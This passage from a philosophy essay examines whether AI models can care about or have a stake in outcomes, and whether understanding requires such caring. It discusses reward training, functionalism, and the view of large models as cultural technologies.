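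Others reply that reward training gives a system goals. In Dennett's sense, it clearly can. If a program learned the penguin game this way, the easiest way to predict its next move would be to suppose that it wanted to avoid the bees. But the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the program. After training, the rewards usually stop, and nothing in the program changes when a bee catches the penguin. So a program can have a goal in this sense without failure being bad for it.

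This doesn't prove that nothing matters to the program. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' fear of snakes, and we still mind being bitten even though we no longer gain a reward for each snake we avoid. Shakeri considers a similar objection, that brains also minimize prediction error. He answers that a zebra does so to stay alive, while a program has no purpose beyond reducing the error. That answer makes having a stake depend on being an organism, so it gives no independent reason to deny that a machine could have a stake.

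Some writers who find present models indifferent think engineers could change this. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest artificial drives that would make some continuations matter more than others. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) calls even the most advanced models dangerously indifferent but argues that we can make them more responsible by strengthening their ability to take account of time and finitude. Both proposals assume that a machine could have something like a stake without being alive.

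### Comprehension and motivation

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how it is organized and connected with other states, not on what it is made of. *Intentionality and Computationalism* describes what a program called COUNT would contain in order to understand counting. It would remember the last time it counted to a hundred, know facts such as that 4 is even, and know that counting requires matching each object with one numeral in order. It could also answer questions about all this in English. None of these features involves a body or caring about the result.

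Counting is an easy example for a functionalist because it requires no feelings. Embarrassment is harder, but a functionalist can say that it is also an organized set of states, which begins with the belief that others have seen a mistake and leads to a wish to hide. If so, a machine could be embarrassed. Functionalism would then be compatible with the claim that understanding requires a stake, and would conflict only with the claim that the stake must belong to an organism.

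*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals couldn't calculate, while many now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions and perceptions we share with animals. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any requirement that happens to exclude the latest candidate for having a mind. But it doesn't show that the requirement is wrong, since a mind might need both the ability to calculate and the emotions and perceptions that machines lack.

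A more direct reply is that caring affects what people do, not what they understand. Shakeri unintentionally supports this reply by citing a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about patients with prefrontal brain damage, who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Shakeri takes this as a sign that thought depends on care. But a patient who spends an hour comparing Tuesday with Thursday for an appointment must understand what the two days are and what an appointment is, even though she has lost the ability to choose a day.

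Caring can still help people understand. A father reading his son's school report may notice that the teacher no longer mentions any friends, while an indifferent reader would see only good marks. But a stranger with experience of such reports might notice it too. If so, caring makes readers more likely to notice what is there, whereas Haugeland's argument requires caring to be part of understanding itself.

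The two views make different predictions about new cases. Researchers could test them by asking models to explain stories about kinds of embarrassment that hardly anyone has described before, such as blunders in a made-up society with unfamiliar manners. If the models did as well as people, that would count heavily against Haugeland's claim about competent use, but if they did well only on familiar kinds of embarrassment, that would give the claim some support. Neither result would show whether a machine that explains a blush understands it in the sense that requires caring, because a machine that doesn't care lacks that kind of understanding by definition.

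### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. The price of bread summarizes what thousands of farmers, bakers and shoppers know, while leaving out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly summarizes and rearranges an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's replies. Farrell and colleagues compare the chatbot's personality with Peter Rabbit's, because people have always used invented characters to pass on information.

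If Farrell and colleagues are right to compare models with markets, objecting that a model doesn't care is as misplaced as objecting that a price doesn't care. But something that passes on culture can also be an agent, as a schoolteacher is. The comparison therefore can't show by itself that models lack understanding, and Farrell and colleagues also rely on a list of things that agents do: perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them in the light of evidence, and design new goals.

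The list doesn't include being alive or being able to die. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do all these things, since brains do, but they thought in 2025 that existing systems were far from doing so. They also didn't expect larger models of the same design to do them all.

Their view is easier to test than most of the others, at least for a language model running as an agent. Such a system already does some of the things on the list, though its goals normally come from a user. Suppose Maya's agent had access to her inbox but was told only to keep the website running. It noticed the complaints about the queue, traced them to the time in the confirmation emails, and proposed changing it to 7.00. If it regularly did this sort of thing in businesses it had never encountered, Farrell and colleagues would have to give up the claim that such systems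 are far from being agents, whether or not the agent cared about the queue.
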